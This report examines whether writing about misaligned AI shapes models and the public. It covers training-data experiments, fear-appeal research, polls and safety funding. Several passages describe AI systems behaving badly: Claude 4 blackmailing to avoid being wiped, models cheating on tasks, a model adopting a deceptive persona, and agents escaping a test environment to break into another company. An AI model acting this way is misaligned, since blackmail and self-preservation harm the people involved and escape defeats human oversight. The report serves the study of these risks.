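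Early experiments showed that a model can act on a description of itself. Researchers trained one on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment closer to the real worry, using two sets of invented documents. One set said that Claude, its AI model, never cheats on its tasks, and the other said that it cheats constantly. The model trained on the second set cheated more on a hard task where cheating was possible.

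Those experiments took an existing model and trained it further on concentrated documents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned action and one tempting misaligned action. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly faithful to the model's own. About two thirds of the questions came from articles about AI safety and the rest from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before post-training.

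| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the fairer test because the researchers wrote no invented documents to match its questions. They wrote nearly 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question, so a model could do well or badly on those questions by absorbing something close to the answers.

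Ordinary discussion of AI seems to make these small models choose worse, since removing it cut misaligned answers by 14 to 18 percentage points. Some of that drop may reflect a lack of information about AI, because the filter removed ordinary discussion along with stories about evil machines. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so misaligned rates of 45% and 51% suggest no settled preference more than they suggest malice.

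The additional documents about misaligned AI had surprisingly little effect. They came to about 5 billion tokens in pretraining, roughly as much text as four million essays of a thousand words, but they raised misaligned answers by six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Any one essay about doom must have an effect far too small to measure.

### Does later training remove the effect?

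Post-training mostly removed the harmful effect and left the helpful one. In Anthropic's experiment with invented documents, every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating, although a slight increase remained in one condition. Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, the model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. They suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it. However, when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

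The model trained on documents about aligned AI kept its advantage after post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, it gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Adding these documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a company could apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered scores on tests of general ability by only two to four points.

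These were small models answering two-option questions, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Better evidence about large models comes from Anthropic's study of why Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail. In a fictional test, the model discovers that a company is about to wipe it and that the person responsible is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that post-training had not caused the blackmail but had failed to prevent it. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It also behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude.

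They then trained a model on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and on stories about admirable AI characters. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later training. Training on conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma worked even better. A small set of these conversations cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%.

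Critics had accused members of the AI Futures Project of helping to bring about the danger they described in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining and will matter more still as companies devote a larger share of their computing power to it. It points out that Claude seems to share Anthropic's concern for animal welfare, which most writing on the internet does not.

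A reader replied that a model may still fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training did not cover, as Anthropic found with the blackmail. These situations matter most, because no developer can rehearse the moment when an AI could really take over.

But members of the AI Futures Project also noticed that the theory is good news if it is true. If stories about bad AI can make AI bad, developers can improve it with stories about good AI, as the later experiments suggest. The classic pessimistic argument is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek power, even without examples from fiction. Anyone who blames doom writing for hostile AI, though, has to believe that the hostility comes partly from the training text, which companies can change.

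### Fiction or safety writing?

Nobody has shown whether science fiction or technical writing has more influence on what models expect of AI. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed both together, so it could not separate their effects. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction, but they did not trace where it learned this.

Anthropic was bolder in public. It wrote on X that it thought Claude's blackmail threats came originally from online writing in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A critic argued in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* that the data fit other explanations equally well. (A hyperstition is an idea that makes itself real.) The model might have copied human blackmailers, such as an employee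 about to lose his job, or later training might have given it a weak desire for power. Training on good stories would have reduced the blackmail in either case. Others in the discussion thought Anthropic's evidence useful, though not conclusive.

The best evidence against safety writing comes from Anthropic. According to Transformer, the company's report on Claude 4 said that during training the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, probably because it had learned from the transcripts. Anthropic needed extra measures to remove the behaviour. Safety research can also teach a model how people try to catch it, which novels rarely can. Alek Westover of Redwood Research would filter such descriptions out of training data, so that a hostile model would have to work out its own ways round the safeguards and would be more likely to make a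 mistake.

None of these experiments tests fatalism. They vary how AI behaves in the text, not whether the writer thinks people can prevent a disaster. A hopeful campaigner who describes a scheming machine in detail to win support for a treaty contributes the same kind of text as someone who has given up.

The results also don't suggest that people should stop writing about the danger. On the textbook questions, models gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when discussion of AI was removed from their training text, and 6% when good examples were added. Many of the good examples openly discussed the danger by describing an AI that considers a harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses otherwise. Companies also decide what text to train on. In 2025 a commenter on Turner's post predicted that people would use his idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against doomers (*Self-fulfilling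 misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*). Many popular accounts did later treat Anthropic's statement as proof that writing about misaligned AI is the root of the problem. The critic of that statement replied that a company that trains a dangerous AI on old stories is responsible for the result, not the novelists, most of whom had no idea anyone would use their work this way.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

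AI also has examples of Merton's "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because people act on it. In the blackmail case, safety writers had argued for years that a capable AI would resist being switched off, so researchers built tests for it. Anthropic published its models' failures in 2025 and changed its safety training, and it reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer blackmails anyone in those tests. Turner's warning had a similar result. Tice and colleagues write that their paper, which describes an inexpensive way to reduce the problem he feared, would not exist without essays by him and three other writers.

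Other cases are harder to classify. About 25 years ago, Amodei read an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that urged humanity to give up whole areas of dangerous technology. He thought it too pessimistic then and still does, but says it had a profound effect on him. He later spent much of his career on the dangers of AI, and also founded one of the companies building it.

Whether a warning fulfils or defeats itself depends on what people did because of it and whether their actions raised or lowered the danger. The answer is fairly clear when researchers can run a comparison, either by training two models that differ only in their training text or by testing one model before and after a repair. They can't do this for the founding of DeepMind, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Altman's remark shows that a warning led to OpenAI, but whether OpenAI has made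 a catastrophe more likely depends on what other companies would have done in its place.

The blackmail case also avoids the usual problem that a successful warning looks like a false alarm afterwards. Anthropic recorded the fault before fixing it, so the warning was right, at least about that behaviour in a fictional test. Companies could collect more evidence of this kind by testing each new model in a closed environment before any safety training and publishing the results. If models grew more dangerous over the years before safety training but stayed safe after it, the warnings would deserve some of the credit.

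## Do doom messages make the public act or give up?

Frightening messages about AI make people more worried and, in some experiments, more willing to support restrictions. The experiments have not shown that these messages make people give up, but researchers have hardly looked for this effect. Most researchers measured concern, and only one team counted how many people then took action.

Anthropic could act on the warnings about blackmail because it could retrain its own model, but a nurse who reads that AI may kill everyone has no such direct control. She can vote, sign a petition or talk to her friends, or she can decide that the matter is out of her hands and think about something else.

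### Fear and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into protecting themselves. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, set out the best-known theory of why fear appeals sometimes fail in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She called it the extended parallel process model, and it works like this:

1. People judge the threat by asking how bad it is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems small, they ignore the message.
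2. If the threat seems serious, they become frightened and judge their efficacy. This has two parts, the belief that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and the belief that they can carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy seems high, they try to control the danger. If it seems low, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

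For example, a smoker who thinks that quitting prevents cancer, and that she can quit, may buy nicotine patches. One who has failed to quit five times may stop looking at the warning on the packet. Witte applied the model to environmental as well as health risks in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

In the case of AI, a campaigner might say that superintelligence would kill everyone and that a treaty could prevent it. The model predicts that this message will prompt people to act if they think a treaty would work and that they can help bring one about. Race fatalists doubt that governments would ever sign or obey a treaty, so the model predicts that they are more likely to reject the message.

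People may fail to act on a doom message for two reasons. Some decide that the danger is exaggerated, and others decide that it is real but nothing can be done. In a survey of concern, the first group would appear reassured and the second worried. Only the second group is fatalistic, and to identify them the survey would also need a question about whether people think anything can be done.

### What decades of experiments found

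The meta-analysis *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined the results of 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Each comparison tested a frightening message against a milder one or no message, and measured whether people did what the message recommended or said they intended to.

On average, the frightening message moved people towards the recommended action by 0.31 standard deviations. This is a modest effect. It would put the average person in the frightened group at about the 62nd percentile of the other group. The effect depended on what the message said about the recommended action:

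| What the message said | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The action works | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 |
| The action may not work | 0.23 |

Witte was right that response efficacy matters, since telling people that the action works roughly doubled a message's effect. But telling people that they could carry it out made no significant difference, and messages that cast doubt on the action still moved people in the intended direction.

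Dolores Albarracín had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review of 127 articles and more than 27,000 people. She said of fear appeals that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire", according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). The two reviews are not independent, because she worked on both and they share many experiments.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which some researchers argue that fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases.

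The reassuring average may also not apply to warnings about AI, because the messages that cast doubt on the action were far from hopeless. One told people that they could still catch HIV while using a condom, but condoms are still well worth using. Bigsby and Albarracín did not report a category of messages telling people that nothing would help, which is what a fatalist would tell them.

About 80% of the messages concerned health, where people can usually protect themselves. Eleven comparisons dealt with the environment or society, where one person can do little, and their average effect was only 0.06.

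Many of the experiments also measured intentions rather than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and only one of them checked whether people got vaccinated. That article found no difference in vaccination between people who had seen a fear appeal and people who had not.

Climate change is the closest parallel that researchers have tested, since it is also a global danger that nobody can prevent alone, and some people say it is already too late. A team led by Madalina Vlasceanu and Kimberly Doell tried eleven short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One described the consequences of climate change in gloomy terms, and it increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most. But none of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and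 several led them to do less. Gloomy messages may therefore encourage easy actions but not those that take more effort. The team did not measure whether anyone became more fatalistic.

### How doom messages change opinions about AI

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing, and the others each read an article about how AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article described only the danger, another stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the last moved from fear to hope.

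The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of people who read nothing, and its readers were a third as likely to rate it as extremely low. The article would have raised estimates further if readers had found it as credible as the hopeful one.

Every article increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article had the largest effect, though the differences between the articles were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, as Witte's model would predict. Yet fear was also associated with more support for regulation, and the frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. If fear without hope had made many readers give up, support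 for a pause should have fallen.

The student wrote all three articles, so they may have differed in more than emotional tone. The student also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did.

Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called such talk fearmongering and urged people to discuss present risks instead. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential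 risks, present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms lower after reading about extinction, but the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than a catastrophe.

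*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people who spent an hour with Soares, a leading pessimist, which is very different from reading headlines. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Soares presented the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

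The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the shift, because people chose from broad bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up one band. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their answers most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

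These estimates are a poor measure of fatalism, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Even Ana, the imaginary researcher who campaigns for a treaty, would have chosen the highest band. The other answers suggest that the audience had not given up. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, although 93% had already agreed at least somewhat.

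The event had no control group, and people who choose to attend a talk on this subject are not typical. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and the audience answered the second survey right after his talk, when some may have felt pressure to agree. The survey could not show whether the audience's views lasted or whether anyone acted on them.

### From concern to action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is a poor theme for a public campaign. They give three psychological reasons:

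- People avoid reminders of their own death.
- They underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic to them.
- They engage more easily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives.

A study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and chose the ones they found most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

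This kind of ranking cannot show whether the lowest-ranked message works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade six people in a hundred to write to their representative, and a message about extinction would persuade four who would otherwise have done nothing. The extinction message would rank last, but it would also rank last if it persuaded nobody or discouraged people who had planned to write. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and the researchers did not check whether anyone wrote.

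Jobs were the strongest theme, but people in focus groups who cared a great deal about them seldom saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. They evidently felt able to help themselves, and this gave them no reason to demand a law.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recorded real behaviour, although their subject was jobs and the economy, not extinction. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement on AI and automation by a fictional politician, and the rest read no statement. Everyone could then choose one of three Change.org petitions or none, and those who chose one received a link to it at the end of the survey.

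Almost 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Some of the drop may be due to a delay, since the polling company did not let the researchers offer the petition link straight away. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about every other study that relies on what people say they will do.

The pessimistic statement raised the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene by nearly seven percentage points. It did not change the share who said they would sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced it by about three points. The researchers could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements, so they don't know which statement led to the most actual signatures. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects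 on policy opinions had disappeared.

The pessimistic statement also ended by promising policies to protect workers, so it offered a response as well as a threat. The frightening article in the Oxford experiment offered no response, but did not say that one was impossible. None of these AI studies tested a message saying that catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, or asked people directly whether they thought anyone could still prevent it. The closest measure was the Oxford student's question about whether regulation would work.

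### Credibility and crying wolf

Campaigners might expect a closer danger to alarm people more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024, in a study described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, with each group given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group saw no date.

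Only the 2060 date clearly increased worry about losing work to AI. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable than a date two years away. None of the dates had much effect on support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. People might react differently to a predicted date for extinction, which is a much less familiar danger than unemployment, but they may well find such a date even harder to believe.

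A real event can make a forecast more believable. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that Engagious, a research company, held just before and after the details came out. Participants recorded their reactions as they listened to arguments for AI safety rules.

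In the July groups, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the company replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it. Many were horrified, and a catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them. The company gave no figures. It had also rewritten other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole change. Still, the result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people respond more to concrete events than to abstract dangers.

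People may also stop taking warnings seriously if they hear them for years and nothing terrible follows. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, has said that the AI safety movement has a "crying wolf problem" because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. Others say that people have always predicted disaster from new technology, and give trains and electricity as examples.

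A writer sympathetic to the movement found no credible expert who had thought that railways or electricity would end the world, although Victorian doctors worried that train travel could drive passengers mad and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a machine for smashing particles together, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists agreed that it was safe. By contrast, many of the people warning about AI are experts. The millennium bug, also often cited as a false alarm, may be closer to a warning that worked, because programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle the year 2000.

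The writer also asked people on Twitter for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and no one supplied one. This was a weak test, because the request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of whom already agreed with the writer. Most of the supposed examples were calls for regulation, not predictions, and someone can want a rule against a danger they consider unlikely.

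The writer conceded part of the charge because some advocates had proposed strict rules for systems no more powerful than ones already in use, which then proved harmless. Yudkowsky refuses to give a date, so time cannot prove him wrong. The writer thought it would be fair to accuse the movement of crying wolf if ten years passed without an AI capable of taking power from humanity.

People who treat doom as certain risk far more credibility than people who call it a serious possibility. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is right or that there is no danger at all. If the forecaster gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and none happens, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because that was likely either way. If the forecaster gave a 95% chance, it should fall to about 5%. A decade without catastrophe wouldn't count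 against a conditional warning like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as long as nobody had built a superintelligence.

Listeners rarely do this arithmetic, and they may blame a whole movement for its most extreme members. The writer therefore advised advocates to stress their uncertainty. A reader objected that advocates will find it very hard to get urgent political action if they hedge every message, and that sounding too confident only hurts their credibility with technical people. The Oxford experiment partly supports both, since participants found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, but it did more to increase support for a pause.

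### Does the public think anyone can govern AI?

Polls in 2026 show that Americans want the government to control AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters that June. It found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. People tend to agree with statements like these, so questions that made them choose between two policies are more informative:

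| Choice | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |

The ban in these questions would last until research proved the more powerful systems safe. Most voters chose it when the only alternative was no regulation, but most chose standards when standards were offered. Opinion on data centres followed the same pattern. When the alternative was data centres with no special rules for AI, 57% wanted to ban them from their area, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules. Many people who support a ban may simply want some kind of control.

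These answers show what voters want, not what they think is possible. Someone can want a guaranteed off switch and still be sure that no company will ever install one. A pollster could separate the two by asking whether a law or treaty would work if governments passed it, and how likely governments are to pass it. Race fatalists would say governments are unlikely to pass it, and people who think superintelligence will end in disaster under any rules would say it wouldn't work.

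In the focus groups, some liberals who supported specific rules doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, yet most of them supported a binding international agreement. In the July groups, people supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

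## How has pessimism changed what AI safety money and organisations do?

Doubts about alignment research led MIRI to put most of its effort into persuading governments to halt AI development, a strategy that depends on public support. Similar doubts have led some donors to pay for campaigns. Pessimism explains much less of what the field as a whole does. The largest funder has greatly increased its spending on technical research since 2024, and it gives reasons other than pessimism.

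### Why MIRI put policy ahead of research

In January 2024, MIRI ranked policy and communications above research. It planned to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a wide audience, and continue some research. If governments were not ready for a halt, it wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws and technology to shut down a dangerous project later.

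MIRI's main worry about research was time. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. If alignment needs another 30 years of work at the present pace, doubling the pace would cut this to 15 years, which is still too late, but a treaty that delayed AGI by 21 years would leave enough time. If alignment needs only 12 years, doubling the pace would be enough without a treaty. So doubts about technical research favour campaigning only if the gap is too wide for more research money to close and governments might agree to a halt. A race fatalist can accept that the gap is too wide but think governments won't agree to a halt, and then has little reason to fund either research or campaigning.

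Yudkowsky and Soares also thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted researchers to find ways of enhancing human minds first, so that smarter people could solve the problem. On this view, more money for today's alignment researchers would help little even if governments signed a treaty.

One MIRI member dissented from the new order of priorities in the announcement itself, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. This person expected more from technical evidence aimed at regulators, government scientists and laboratory leaders than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

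MIRI began cutting its research in late 2020, more than two years before it turned to policy, so campaigning did not displace the research. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. By the end of 2025 it had a communications team of about seven, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a governance team that had helped draft an international agreement. It still supported a small amount of alignment research.

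### Would donors pay for the new strategy?

MIRI raised so much in 2020 and 2021 that it ran no fundraiser for six years, so it did not know whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund campaigning. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, finish the year with $10 million in reserve, and spend about $8 million in 2026. It prefers to hold two years' spending in reserve, so it was $6 million short of its target.

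MIRI (2025) therefore asked donors for $6 million that December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which then distributed money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, promised to match the first $1.6 million. The appeal raised about $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). This was 57% of the goal but still the best result in the institute's history. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, but the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money that came from individuals. At least some earlier supporters were evidently willing to give again after MIRI changed direction.

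In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the appeal, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI says that its reserves have roughly tripled. It did not publish either donor's reasons, so although the gifts show that the new strategy can attract money, the donors may not share MIRI's opinion of humanity's chances. MIRI also suspects that falling cryptocurrency prices reduced donations in late 2025, because donors with crypto wealth had given more in boom years. Its income may therefore depend on markets as well as on what people think of its arguments.

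### How much money the field has

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also provide most of the money for the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it changed its name to reflect its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

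Coefficient Giving's figures below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the other funders' figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, itself a small funder, collects the amounts that others publish and estimates the rest. A dash means Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security and training people for the field) | $168M | $351M | over $1,000M expected |
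| OpenAI Foundation | — | $0 | $250M estimated |
| Longview Philanthropy | — | $60M | $200M target |
| Macroscopic | — | $30M | up to $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41M | $35M | $64M |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $5–6M | $1.2M | $4M expected |

The 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders also give to one another, and several of the 2026 amounts are only hoped for. Even so, funding has probably grown severalfold in a year. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total.

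Older totals are less reliable. Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-written reference site, repeats an estimate from LessWrong that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent about $336 million on AI safety up to 2024. If that is roughly right, the $352 million it approved in August 2026 alone was more than it had committed in all those years. But its public list of grants lags behind its spending. A reader of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) warned that the list might omit as much as half of the organisation's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and Manifund found that a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 was still missing.

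Dividing the money by type of work is harder. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong analysis, found that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the events it counted in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. It also found that yearly funding for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Much governance work is research, and supporters of advocacy have estimated that governance organisations employ about three people on research for every one on advocacy.

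### Who pays for campaigns

Groups that campaign for a pause are new and mostly small. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, two months after the open letter calling for a pause. It now has national branches. PauseAI US wants an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development. Holly Elmore (2024) wrote in *AMA PauseAI US needs money* that her group had only enough money to last until the end of the year, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it several small early grants and then nothing in its main round.

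The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not object to restricting AI, and Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off switches. In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million in grants, about 86% of it for AI work, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025). The three largest grants in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) went to the AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute and MIRI, which all try to influence the public or governments. None of them mainly does alignment research. The published list, which the fund says is not quite complete, has no grant to PauseAI. A funder can therefore want governments to restrain AI and still prefer reports, polls and treaty drafts to street protests.

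The fund's administrators gave one such reason in 2026. According to Manifund, they do not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Someone could object to these ways of campaigning whether they thought a pause was hopeless or likely.

Even supporters of advocacy accept that research is safer to fund. A failed research project usually wastes only money, while a failed campaign can make AI a partisan issue or lead to a bad law. Amodei believes that some of the warnings of 2023 and 2024 did this kind of damage.

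Individual donors have been more open about the role of pessimism. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours groups that ask governments to pause or slow AI, citing a "disturbingly high probability" that researchers will not solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. Another essayist on the forum expected that if humanity survives it will be through luck, but still called for a pause as the least bad plan. This near-fatalistic view made the essayist more interested in political action.

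Some pessimists also help decide where other people's money goes. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of SFF's twelve evaluators in 2025, though they sat on a different panel from the one that recommended nearly all of MIRI's $1.6 million. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a grant-making platform that opened in 2026 and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. By the start of November the platform had not published its grants, so outsiders could not compare Yudkowsky's and Soares's choices with those of more hopeful evaluators.

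### Did pessimism move the money?

Coefficient Giving doubled its spending on technical safety, security and training between 2024 and 2025, and expects to nearly triple it in 2026. This suggests that doubts about alignment research are not driving the largest donors. One reason Coefficient Giving gives for the increase is that many experts, and the head of its own AI work, now expect transformative AI sooner than they did. The other is that it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well.

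Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million that is missing from the public list, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, puts the risk of extinction at about half. So a very high p(doom) need not turn researchers or funders away from technical work. MIRI and Coefficient Giving both think AGI may come soon and feel they must hurry, but they disagree about whether money can speed up alignment research enough to matter.

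ChatGPT's release explains the rise of campaigning better than despair does. The reaction of the public and policymakers to it was one of MIRI's reasons for changing course. Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" in April 2022, but PauseAI began only in 2023, when a large audience had used a chatbot and heard the warnings. The governance funding figures in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Funding rose from $0.4 million to $18.4 million over five years, which could reflect a jump after ChatGPT or steady growth at slightly more than double each year.

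The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had planned to give large sums to work on catastrophic risks, collapsed in November 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* reports that this removed a significant source of planned money and that other funders partly filled the gap. The collapse helps explain why some groups were short of money afterwards, but not why a donor with money left would choose campaigns over research, or the reverse.

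AI companies' own spending could lead donors to spend less on technical safety research or more. The companies employ many safety researchers, so a donor might decide to pay for things they won't, such as a campaign to stop them. But the companies also make outside research more expensive. Coefficient Giving says it now pays for larger computing budgets and higher salaries so that its grantees can compete for talented people. Part of the growth in technical spending may therefore reflect higher prices. The companies' direct support for outsiders is small by comparison. In one round, the AI Safety Fund gave a little over $5 million to 11 projects, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading laboratories.

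MIRI and the forum donor both said that doubts about alignment research changed their decisions, which is direct evidence that pessimism mattered in these cases. For most of the money, the only evidence is timing. Between 2022 and 2026 pessimism became more prominent, but AI also improved quickly, forecasters expected advanced AI sooner, and technology fortunes grew. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes by looking at yearly funding totals.

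### An overdue change, or a harmful one?

Many readers welcomed MIRI's 2024 announcement. One, who had long hoped for the change, reasoned that if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down the work that makes AI more powerful. MIRI's record supports part of this argument, since it had tried a series of technical plans for about twenty years and its leaders thought none had succeeded. Continuing to fund methods it no longer believed in would have wasted its donors' money.

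Another reader thought the change would probably do net harm, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

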